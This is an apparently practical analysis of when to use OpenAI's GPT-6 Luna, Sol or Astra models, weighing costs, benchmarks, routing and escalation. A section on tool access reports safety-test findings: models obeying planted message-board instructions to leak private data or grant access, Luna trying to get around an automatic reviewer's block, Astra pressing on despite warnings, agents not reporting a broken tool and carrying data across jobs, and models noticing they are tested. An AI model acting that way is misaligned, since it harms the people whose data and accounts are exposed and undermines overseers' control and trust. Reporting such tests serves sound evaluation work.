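The simplest way to deal with omissions is to make the summary more like extraction, with a field for each required fact. For a customer service call, the fields could be the customer's problem, what the employee promised, the deadline and any amount of money. If Luna leaves out the deadline, a program can detect the empty field. This doesn't help with important points that nobody thought to ask for, so it suits calls and support tickets better than, say, the correspondence in a legal dispute.

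Luna's low price is a weak reason to use it for summaries that a person will read and act on. At the batch's prices, a summary of a 3,000-token document costs less than a tenth of a cent on Luna and nine tenths of a cent on Sol. The difference is worth about one second of a reader's time at $30 an hour. Luna's price matters more when software produces hundreds of thousands of summaries and people open only a few.

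### How Luna's mistakes show, and what to do about them

Some failures are easy to see, such as an empty field or a date in the wrong format, but most wrong values look just like right ones. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, warns that language models are overconfident and can describe a misread value as fluently as a correct one. Asking Luna whether it is sure is therefore a weak check.

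Content Understanding instead uses a separate model to give each field a confidence score between 0 and 1. It also links each value to its source in the document, which makes invented values easier for a reviewer to spot. But if Luna copies the subtotal instead of the total, the link leads to a real number on the page, and catching the mistake takes arithmetic or an attentive reviewer.

A large insurance company used these scores and links to decide which values its staff should review, and Filcik reports that this cut the review work by nearly half compared with its earlier system. The company first had to calibrate the scores on its own documents. Baeke (2026) built a small invoice reader on the service and experimented with it, and in *Azure Content Understanding* advises against relying on the confidence score alone. OpenAI also has finance experts review the data that its own contract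 agent extracts.

Confidence scores may also be less reliable with small models. In Microsoft's August tests, the quality of the scores dropped significantly with GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and Microsoft told customers to avoid both models where the scores matter. GPT-6 Luna may not have this problem, but a company that plans to review only low-scoring fields should check first. At ten seconds per field, the extra $855 for Sol would pay for about 10,000 reviews. If worse scores mean that staff have to review more than an extra tenth of the fields, Luna costs more than Sol. Microsoft also advises setting a separate threshold for each field and recalibrating whenever the model changes.

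When Luna makes too many mistakes, the instructions are the first thing to change. Microsoft recommends improving the field descriptions before adding examples, because a clear description often solves the problem without more data. For example, "total" could mean several numbers on an invoice, so "amount due, including tax and after credits" is a better description. IT之家 reports that OpenAI similarly suggests giving the GPT-6 models the goal, the audience, the constraints and what counts as finished, instead of long lists of steps.

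The next step is to add labeled examples. *Closing the Last Mile in Document AI*, a post on a Microsoft blog (chu_lahlou, 2026), promises up to 40% higher accuracy from a few examples, but Luna's gain of 2.34 percentage points is a more realistic expectation for documents that the model already reads fairly well. Including five full examples of 3,300 tokens each in every request would add $165 to the cost of the batch on Luna without caching. That is 7 cents per avoided error, a third of what it costs to avoid one by moving to Sol. If the examples are the same every time and come at the start of the request, caching lowers this to less than a cent per avoided error. Someone also has to label the five documents, but that matters little for a batch this size.

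After that, the company can raise Luna's reasoning effort. The strongest evidence that this helps comes from the previous Luna on a different task, searching the web for hard-to-find facts. In the copy of OpenAI's guide that Tabbit posted, GPT-5.6 Luna at extra-high effort scored 84.04% on the BrowseComp benchmark for $1.33, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27. More effort probably helps less with extraction. It may help Luna work out which of two dates is the due date, but it won't make a blurred scan legible. Trying it is inexpensive, since even 3,000 reasoning tokens per document would bring Luna's total bill for the batch to only $195.

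OpenAI's guide also quotes an engineer at Hypha, a customer, who says that GPT-5.6 Luna keeps 98% of GPT-5.5's extraction accuracy at one-eighteenth of the cost. If GPT-5.5 got 95% of fields right, Luna would get about 93%, and errors would rise by nearly 40%. Error rates are better for comparing extraction models, because accuracy figures above 90% make large differences look small.

If none of this is enough, the remaining option is Sol. The whole batch may not have to go there, because the errors often come from a few layouts or a single supplier. If a tenth of the documents cause most of the errors and the company can recognize them beforehand, sending only those to Sol brings the bill to about $130 instead of $900.

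## Choosing between Sol and Astra for coding, agent work and hard problems

Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol but was barely more accurate on Microsoft's extraction test, so only harder work could justify its price. Under the September division, Sol builds features, reviews code, debugs and analyzes data, while Astra is kept for the hardest jobs. Most of the evidence on when to use each model comes from OpenAI's own tests, though independent testers have supplied some of the missing cost figures.

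### Sol's results at launch

OpenAI reported Sol's results on five tests. AutomationBench has agents carry out business workflows across 47 tools. DeepSWE and FrontierCode test software engineering. OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use, and OpenAI ran only the tasks that work offline. OpenAI also lists Agents' Last Exam among its computer-use tests.

The table combines Sol's results, from *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, with the scores OpenAI published for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol three weeks earlier. Sol's effort setting is in brackets. For Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the table shows each model's best score at any setting.

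| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Above Claude Opus 5 at max (xhigh) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 9% of Opus 5's |
| Agents' Last Exam | 56.4% (max) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 60% below Opus 5's |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8% (max) | 74.1% | 72.7% | About 80% below Claude Fable 5's |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline | 60.5% (xhigh) | 72.6% | 65.7% | About 80% below Opus 5's at medium |
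| FrontierCode 1.1, Extended / Main | Level with Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh | 64.5% / 53.3% | 60.6% / 47.5% | "Much lower" than Fable 5.1's |

OpenAI picked a different Anthropic model, or a different setting of the same one, for almost every comparison. On DeepSWE it compared Sol with Fable 5, which scored 69.9%, rather than Opus 5, which scored 73.7%. On OSWorld it used Opus 5 at medium effort, which scored 60.3%, although Opus 5 reached 70.2% at its best. Comparing costs at equal scores is reasonable, but a customer who needs Opus 5's extra ten points on OSWorld can't get them from Sol at any quoted price.

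The comparisons with rival models also went out of date quickly. On the day Sol came out, Franzen was already writing about "the new Opus 5.5", which cost twice as much per token as Sol, and a week later OpenAI was using Opus 5.5 for comparison. Anyone choosing between Sol and Astra can mostly ignore the rivals and compare the two models in the table.

Sol trails Astra by about 3 points on Agents' Last Exam, 5 on DeepSWE and 12 on OSWorld. The gap on FrontierCode is probably small, since Fable 5.1's best scores were 63.6% and 50.9%. The gap on AutomationBench could be up to about 15 points, if Opus 5 at max effort reached its best score of 26.9%. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code without needless test files, so customers who want similar results should probably do the same.

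GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE and OSWorld. The OSWorld comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-6 Sol was tested at xhigh and might do better at max, but its DeepSWE score is already from max. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report with an appendix on Sol and Luna, reports a similar result on two security tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher best score by using more tokens. GPT-6 Sol is half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may not be an upgrade for a company that was happy with the older model on difficult work.

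OpenAI's launch figures don't compare Sol's cost per task with Astra's, but Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, has measured both. According to its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), a task in the company's general index cost $3.26 on Astra at max effort and $1.05 on GPT-6 Sol. Astra therefore cost about three times as much per task, even though its price per token is five times as high. Presumably it used fewer tokens.

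Astra saves more tokens in coding. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding agent tests, cost about the same and scored two points higher. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did then. If GPT-6 Sol uses about as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, a coding task would cost only about twice as much on Astra as on GPT-6 Sol.

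### Debugging, review and data analysis

OpenAI's five tests are more informative about building features than about the other work assigned to Sol. The best evidence on debugging is an internal test in the system card, which uses bugs from AI research that can take experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor and Astra did meaningfully better than the previous generation, though every model solved only some of the problems. Ordinary bugs are much easier, so it seems sensible to start with Sol and try Astra on bugs that someone has already spent an afternoon on.

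No test here measures code review directly. The closest is SEC-Bench Pro, in which models look for security flaws in large JavaScript engines, the programs that run code inside web browsers. Astra scored 85.4%, Sol 66.3% and Luna 34.2%. Most code reviews don't involve looking for flaws in a browser, but Astra's 19-point lead over Sol is a decent reason to choose it for reviewing code that handles passwords or payments.

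The version of Astra released in September will review code for security and write patches, but it won't write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI gives vetted security teams wider access through a separate program, Daybreak.

On OpenAI's internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.5%. There is no figure for GPT-6 Sol. Both scores are low enough that an analyst should check the work, whichever model did it.

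### What Astra adds

OpenAI released Astra before GPT-6 Sol, so the fullest comparison for Astra is with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores below come from OpenAI, and each is again the model's best across all effort levels.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific research workflows) | 64.6% | 22.4% | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 23.3 |
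| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens (long context) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 22.5 |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% | 21.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 1.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 91.5% | 90.4% | 1.1 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 60.3% | 59.9% | 0.4 |

Astra's advantage is large on long jobs with many tools, long contexts and mathematics, but almost nothing on web search. Its biggest and smallest gains are both in science, so "science" is too broad a category for deciding when to use Astra. GPT-6 Sol would change some of these gaps. It narrowed the one on AutomationBench and widened the one on DeepSWE.

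Astra may also be faster. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters if an employee is waiting for the result, because half an hour of their time costs more than the difference in token charges on a typical job.

For very long jobs in Codex, OpenAI gave Astra a new ability to keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. A model can only hold a limited amount of text at once, and earlier models dealt with this by repeatedly summarizing the session. A summary can leave out details such as why an attempted fix didn't work, and the model may then try the same fix again. Astra's notes and search feature was experimental at launch, and users had to switch it on.

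#### An account from early users

The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on it. Its *GPT-6 Astra: an automated AI Engineer you can hire for <$6 an hour* (2026) describes Astra choosing and training models, labeling data, deploying and debugging whole systems, and supervising other agents. One project was an "incomplete but functional" replacement for two commercial services for storing and publishing code. In another, Astra ran and monitored a series of experiments over two days for about $100. The newsletter would otherwise have paid a junior engineer to do this work.

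The $6 in the title is 33 tokens per second at $50 per million tokens, or $5.94 an hour. If those are output tokens, the figure leaves out input, which is usually most of the bill in long agent jobs. The 40-call agent from earlier costs $3.97 on Astra with caching, and only $1 of that is for output. With the same mix, Latent Space's agent would cost nearly $24 an hour, about four times the figure in the title but still cheap compared with hiring an engineer. Running several agents in parallel would cost more.

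Latent Space discloses that it wrote about Astra because OpenAI was the most generous with trial limits. Even if all 20 billion tokens in the trial had been cached input, they would have cost $20,000 at list price. The writers expected similar results from other companies' best models, and they couldn't compare Astra with GPT-6 Sol, which didn't exist yet. Their account is good evidence that Astra can do long engineering jobs, but it isn't evidence about whether Sol would have failed at them.

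OpenAI's launch page also quotes customers. The trading firm Jane Street says that Astra's code needs less iteration to reach production quality, and the video company Higgsfield AI says that Astra used up to 20% fewer tokens than other models it tested. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, praises Astra for noticing unsupported assumptions. These companies know their own work well, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote and wouldn't have included one that found Astra no better than Sol.

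#### Science and mathematics

On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about seven times as many problems as Astra, which solved nearly all of them. On work this hard, Astra's price is often small compared with the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a research calculation costs $3 on Astra, and a wrong answer wastes a day of an expert's time, worth $500. Switching to Sol can't save more than $3, so Astra is worth it even if it succeeds only 0.6 percentage points more often.

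Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Few customers need a model for research mathematics, but those who do have little reason to limit their spending on tokens.

The software around the model, often called a harness, can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that the model has to work out for itself. Willison points out that OpenAI got this score with its own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the benchmark's default harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000 instead of $19,000. A company whose own agent discards the reasoning after every step may therefore get considerably worse results from Astra than the advertised score suggests.

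### When Astra is worth the price

Astra is worth paying for when

(Astra's success rate − Sol's success rate) × cost of a failure > Astra's cost − Sol's cost

The cost of a failure includes the rerun, the time someone spends noticing and fixing the problem, and any damage in the meantime. On the 40-call job with caching, Astra costs $3.97 and GPT-6 Sol $0.79, a difference of $3.18. If success rates match those on DeepSWE, Astra succeeds 5.3 percentage points more often, so it pays off once a failure costs more than $60. If Astra is only about three times as expensive as Sol, as in Artificial Analysis' general index, the threshold falls to about $31.

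A failed attempt at a small feature with good automated tests costs well below either figure. If it takes five minutes of a developer's time, at $60 an hour, and another run on Sol, the total is $5.79. Avoiding that cost 5.3% of the time saves an average of 31 cents per job. Even a perfect model wouldn't justify Astra's price here, because removing all of Sol's failures would save only $1.81 per job.

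Running Sol again, the obvious alternative, helps less than one might expect because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. In results OpenAI published for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. The three extra attempts solved only 29% of the tasks it had failed on the first.

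Even at that rate, retrying is worthwhile for the small feature. Up to three more attempts would raise Sol's success rate from 68.8% to about 78%, above Astra's 74.1% on a single attempt, at an average cost of no more than $1.53. This assumes that coding failures repeat about as often as reverse-engineering failures, which nobody has checked. It also requires tests that show whether a solution is correct.

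Now suppose the job is a change to the code that calculates customers' bills, and a mistake that reaches customers costs $2,000 in refunds and repairs. If every failure reached customers, Astra's 5.3 points would be worth $106. If the company's tests caught nine failures in ten, the points would be worth $10.60, plus a small saving from fewer reruns. Both figures are higher than $3.18, so Astra is the better choice.

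But choosing Astra removes only a small part of the risk. With tests that catch nine failures in ten, the expected loss on the billing job is $62 with Sol and $52 with Astra. If a developer spent half an hour reviewing Sol's change, at a cost of $30, and caught four of every five remaining mistakes, the expected loss would fall by about $50. The review is therefore worth more than the switch to Astra, and a company that can afford Astra for this job can probably afford both.

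The same applies to database migrations, where Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 21 points but still failed more than a third of OpenAI's tasks. A migration written by either model needs to be tested on a copy of the data before it runs on live data. A failure on the copy does much less harm, which weakens the case for Astra.

The success rates are the weakest part of this calculation. The gap between two models on a benchmark can be very different from the gap on a company's own work, and the threshold depends heavily on its size. On the same job, a gain of one point puts the threshold at $318, and a gain of 20 points puts it at $16. Some scores also aren't success rates. The OSWorld figures, for example, include partial credit for unfinished tasks, even though an unfinished task, such as a half-completed tax form, may be worth nothing.

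Astra's safeguards can also cause failures that the benchmarks don't count. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and warns that its extra safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. ChatGPT and Codex may prompt the user to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. A stopped task is a failure for an agent that runs overnight, and a company testing Astra on its own work should count it as one.

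### How close GPT-6.1 Sol came

These figures are for the 22 September version of Sol. OpenAI released an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* that the new version nearly matches Astra on agentic coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's standard token price.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, Wheatley (2026) reported for the technology site SiliconANGLE that GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's score on DeepSWE at roughly a fifth of the cost. On AutomationBench it fell just short of Astra and beat Opus 5.5 at around a third of the cost. On computer use it beat GPT-6 Sol by more than 7%. If that means seven points on OSWorld, GPT-6.1 Sol would score about 68%, still below Astra's 72.6%.

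Artificial Analysis broadly confirmed the claim. It scored GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra overall and two points below on its coding agent index, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher than GPT-6 Sol. The largest improvement was 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI had reported scores of 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on that benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol also invented answers less often than GPT-6 Sol on a test of factual knowledge, although its hallucination rate was still 54%.

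A task in the general index cost $0.72 on GPT-6.1 Sol, less than a quarter of Astra's $3.26 and 31% less than on GPT-6 Sol. Most of the saving over GPT-6 Sol probably comes from the larger discount on cached input, which alone cuts the bill for the 40-call agent by 23%. The saving can't come from shorter output, because GPT-6.1 Sol produces 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol.

For ordinary coding, this leaves almost no reason to choose Astra. If the two models succeed equally often, as on DeepSWE, paying more for Astra gains nothing, however expensive a failure is. If Astra succeeds two percentage points more often, as the coding agent index might suggest, a failure on the 40-call job has to cost about $168 before Astra pays off. The billing code would still justify Astra if its mistakes went undetected, but with tests that catch nine in ten, Astra's advantage on that job is worth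 about $4 against an extra cost of $3.36, so the choice hardly matters.

Astra is still the better choice for mathematics and harder scientific work. OpenAI claims that Sol nearly matches Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, but doesn't mention science. Astra is probably also better for security, where it was far ahead of GPT-6 Sol. Computer use is harder to judge, so anyone whose agents work mainly in desktop software should compare the two directly.

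The pattern repeated with the GPT-6.2 models in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as the original Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, while the new Astra is ahead again. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Terminal-Bench Science and second on a set of hard physics problems. But it scored only 79 to Sol's 78 on a test of planning and acting in the physical world, so the extra cost of Astra again brings much more improvement in some fields than in others.

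### Giving a cheaper model access to tools

An agent with access to email, files or a payment system can do harm even when it finishes its task. The system card includes several tests of whether the models do only what they are authorized to do, and the more expensive models don't always do better.

In one of them, a model working on a browsing task can come across a message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information or approving access for someone who shouldn't have it. GPT-6 Sol took the unauthorized action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, down from 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra and Luna never did so in the runs in which they found it.

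Luna's clean record may be partly due to its limits. It found the board in 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models, and never tried to communicate with anyone there. A model that explores less has fewer chances to misbehave, but it may also miss things the job requires.

Other tests show smaller differences. None of the three models tried to take a forbidden shortcut that OpenAI had planted in a set of very hard security problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 59.6% of cases. When an automatic reviewer blocked a command, Sol and Astra accepted the decision. Luna sometimes tried to get around the block but never succeeded.

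Astra doesn't always obey either. In a test of mostly low-stakes situations, it persisted with an action despite a warning in 17.4% of runs at maximum effort. OpenAI ran this test without the outside controls that would probably stop many of these attempts in practice.

OpenAI also simulated how the models would behave on real coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Sol received a flag for more serious misbehavior on 42 of 50,319 tasks, or 0.083%, which was 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a similar simulation, Astra received about half as many such flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Sol and Astra differ by roughly two tasks in 10,000. Minor flags fell overall with GPT-6 Sol, but those for moving data out of where it belonged increased.

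OpenAI selected many of the tests to provoke bad behavior, so 11% is not the rate to expect in an office. But the models sometimes realize they are being tested. In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of this on 4.76% of tasks and Astra's on 8.83%, which could make both models, especially Astra, look better behaved than they are.

An agent that doesn't report a broken tool is also a problem, because its results look fine. OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed web search while the search tool was broken, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention the failure. Astra failed to mention it in 1.6% of runs at maximum effort and GPT-5.6 Sol in 77.8%. GPT-6 Sol's rate was nearly 16 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, or about 5%. A program that checks whether each search returned anything would catch these cases on any model.

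Controls outside the model, such as an automatic reviewer, can make up for much of the safety difference between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4% on its computer-use safety test, where lower is better. With the automatic reviewer on, Astra's score fell to 1.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 4.3%, which brought the cheaper model close to Astra without the reviewer. There are no such figures for GPT-6 Sol, but the reviewer would probably help it at least as much.

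OpenAI introduced its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions for Astra, but launched Sol and Luna with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. A company that moves an agent from Astra to Sol should check which protections it loses, and may have to add its own.

For most agents, the practical answer is to limit what they can do. An agent that reads incoming email and drafts replies doesn't need permission to send them, and one that reconciles invoices doesn't need permission to pay them. If the job includes paying, a person can approve each payment, or those above a set amount. For Sol, these limits matter most when it reads text from strangers, since the message board is in effect a web page written by someone malicious.

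Long sequences of tasks are a risk on Astra too. OpenAI tested it in dots, its always-on agents, on a series of related jobs whose permissions changed. Moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Starting a fresh session for each client or project prevents some of this but requires a new cache write.

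In principle, the decision rule should count unauthorized actions as another kind of failure. If one such action could cost $50,000, paying the extra $3.18 per job for Astra would break even if it prevented one in about every 15,700 jobs. No test here is precise enough to establish such a small difference between Sol and Astra. Removing the permission that makes the $50,000 loss possible is cheaper and works with either model.

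## Using several models in one workflow

A single job can use several models. For example, Luna can sort incoming requests, Sol can write the requested code, and Astra can take over if the tests keep failing. A company can set fixed rules for each type of job, use a small classifier to predict which model a request needs, try a cheaper model first and escalate if a check fails, or put a strong model in charge of cheaper ones. Fixed rules are the easiest to set up and will often be enough.

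### Fixed rules for each type of job

The company lists its types of job, runs a sample of each on the candidate models and picks the cheapest model that does each type well enough. It records the choices in a table, which its software checks before each request. For example, invoices might go to Luna and code review to Sol. OpenAI's list of models is a ready-made table of this kind. It now has a fourth row, where OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for visual reasoning, precise computer use and clear writing.

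A lookup costs nothing and adds no delay. It keeps each job on one model, which preserves the cache, and anyone can see afterwards why a request went to a particular model.

Such a table can capture much of the benefit of routing. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, the same 294 questions, covering seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model answered 245 correctly in both of two runs, at $7.69 per run. Using a table to assign one model to each combination of task type and language raised the number correct to 262 and lowered the cost to $3.33. Someone who knew in advance which models would answer each question correctly could have reached 274.

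Lee built the table from the same questions used to score it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. When Lee repeated the test unchanged, about 5% of the individual results flipped between right and wrong, so a gain of 17 questions isn't conclusive. The saving is more convincing, since the cost of using the table varied by only about 15% between runs. Nearly 88% of that cost came from one of the 21 combinations, so a company that wants to save more should probably start with its most expensive kind of job.

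Fixed rules work less well when jobs of the same type vary in difficulty. Choosing a model by task type alone led to wrong answers on eight questions that a different model would have answered correctly, and seven of them were coding problems.

### A classifier that predicts which model will be enough

For jobs like these, a small classifier can process each request first to help choose a model. The developer collects past requests, records which models handled them well, and trains the classifier on those records. For each new request, the classifier estimates each model's chance of success, and the software picks the cheapest model whose estimate is above a set threshold. RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) is an early example, trained on data about which answers people preferred.

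Recognizing the type of job is easy. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort sorted 869 tasks into coding and search without a mistake, for about a twentieth of a cent each. Predicting whether Luna can solve a particular coding problem is much harder, but a classifier would have to do that to be worth having.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with the simplest alternative, using the best single model for everything. In its cost tests, routers chose among 13 leading models on 10 datasets, and the best single model was GPT-5. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy for up to 31.7% less money. Several routers didn't beat it at all. The commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models.

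Li and colleagues also tested routers on small models of similar size. The best single model averaged 68.01%, the best router 71.94%, and a fixed choice of one model per dataset 73.10% (*Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, 2026). The fixed choice relied on hindsight, but its higher score suggests that the routers learned little beyond which model suits which kind of question. A perfect choice for every question would have scored 91.64%.

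Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average, and the best was 10 to 30 points below a perfect choice of model. Combining ten times as much training data with larger, better-trained text encoders added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which models are good overall and may need to see part of a model's answer to do much better.

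Nearest neighbor, one of the simplest methods, finds the most similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them. It ranked in the top two on all five benchmarks, so it is a good starting point for a company that wants a classifier. A specialized router can still be better on a narrow kind of work. The router described in *Switchcraft* (2026), designed for agents that call tools, scored 72.7% on multi-step tests, compared with 68.0% for nearest neighbor. GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% on its own, but cost 3.8 times as much.

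### ChatGPT's automatic router

OpenAI gave ChatGPT an automatic router in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it required, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behavior.

Users soon complained. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed bugs in the routing, raised usage limits and brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users. Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of the software company FirstQuadrant, said of the router: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken."

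On 11 December OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). Speed and cost were probably reasons too. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that it reduced ChatGPT's daily users because people preferred fast answers to better ones.

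Paying subscribers kept the router, but in March 2026 OpenAI made it an option in a settings menu, called "Auto-switch to Thinking", as Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. In August, Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider to set the amount of thinking themselves, and free users got a Think button, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

GPT-6 became available in ordinary chat on 7 October. When a subscriber selects it, Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, and Astra at the Pro level. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna according to the release notes, but GPT-5.6 Luna according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT still does some switching automatically. ChatGPT Business has a setting that adds thinking to Instant answers, and subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro are switched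 to GPT-5.6 at medium.

This history is weak evidence against routing through the API, where a developer can log which model answered and test the router's choices. It matters more to a company that wants to put a router behind a chat window, because users get annoyed when an easy question gets a slow answer and can't tell why it was slow.

### Escalation after a failed check

Escalation gives each job to the cheaper model first, checks the result, and passes only the failures to the more expensive model, so nobody has to predict which model a job needs. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023, escalated this way from small models to large ones, but in the tests by Li and colleagues it struggled to save money without losing accuracy. Escalation works best when a program can check the result, as with code that has good tests or an invoice whose items must add up to the total.

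The average cost of a job is:

expected cost = cheap attempt + check + share passed up × dear attempt

If the check is free and both models use the same number of tokens, trying Luna before Sol saves money as long as fewer than 95% of jobs go on to Sol. For trying Sol before Astra, the limit is 80%, or 68% using Artificial Analysis' costs for a whole task. The jobs passed on include those where the check rejects a good result by mistake.

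An expensive check can use up most of the saving. In the batch of documents, an attempt costs 0.045 cents on Luna and 0.9 cents on Sol. If Sol checks Luna's answer by reading it with the 3,000-token document, the check costs 0.66 cents, and trying Luna first saves money only if fewer than about 22% of the documents then need an attempt by Sol.

Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs that cost $0.20 each on Sol and $1 each on Astra. Checking each of Sol's attempts costs $0.05, and the 15% that fail go to Astra. Trying Sol first costs $200 for Sol, $50 for the checks and $150 for Astra, or $400 in total. Sending every job straight to Astra costs $1,000.

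But suppose trying Sol first also causes 30 more undetected failures, meaning wrong results that pass the check and get used. If each one costs the company $20, the $600 saving is gone. A wrong label on a support ticket probably costs less than that, but a wrong figure in a tax return could cost far more.

Escalation also has to be better than using the cheap model alone. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks whether sources support a claim. A cheap model called Jev passed 29.9% of the claims to a leading model, which made the whole system 61 times as expensive as Jev alone. Accuracy rose by 0.83 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The system accepted fewer unsupported claims (19.2% instead of 23.2%), but that difference was only marginally significant. The cost increase would be smaller at OpenAI's prices, but passing 30% of jobs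 from Luna to Sol would still cost seven times as much as using Luna alone.

### When the check misses errors

Thirty extra undetected failures in 1,000 jobs is not a pessimistic figure. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had small open models solve school mathematics problems and asked GPT-4o mini whether each solution was right, without showing it the correct answer. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters. Better models made more convincing mistakes, so upgrading a company's cheap model may make its old check less effective, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

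A better checker costs more and can be too strict. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 missed only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected correct solutions, so 46% of the problems were escalated even though only 39% of the solutions were wrong. These models are old and their rates won't apply to Luna and Sol, but the trade-off probably will.

To learn how many errors its check misses, a company has to have someone grade a random sample of the accepted results, because the check's own results don't show this. When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrected answers, the error rate appeared to be about 3% throughout, based on the checker's verdicts, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

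*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a model checking its own answers can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones it tends to make. Repeating the check may not help much. Three checks that each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 2.7% if they were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same errors.

Models from the same family can miss the same errors, so Sol may be worse at checking Luna's work than its general ability suggests. Running the code or adding up the invoice avoids this problem.

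### A strong model that delegates

The strong model can instead plan the job, give self-contained parts to subagents that run on a cheaper model, read their reports and produce the final result itself. Latent Space saw Astra direct subagents that ran other models.

Gu and Lin's Delegent is a program of this kind, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol plans the work and edits the code, while a small open model searches the code, reads files and runs tests. On 50 DeepSWE tasks, Sol solved 29 both alone and with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 as its helper. The helper reduced the average cost of using Sol from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. Qwen would add about 10 cents at API prices, for a total of $0.81. On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both with and without the helper, and the helper reduced the cost of using Sol by 59%.

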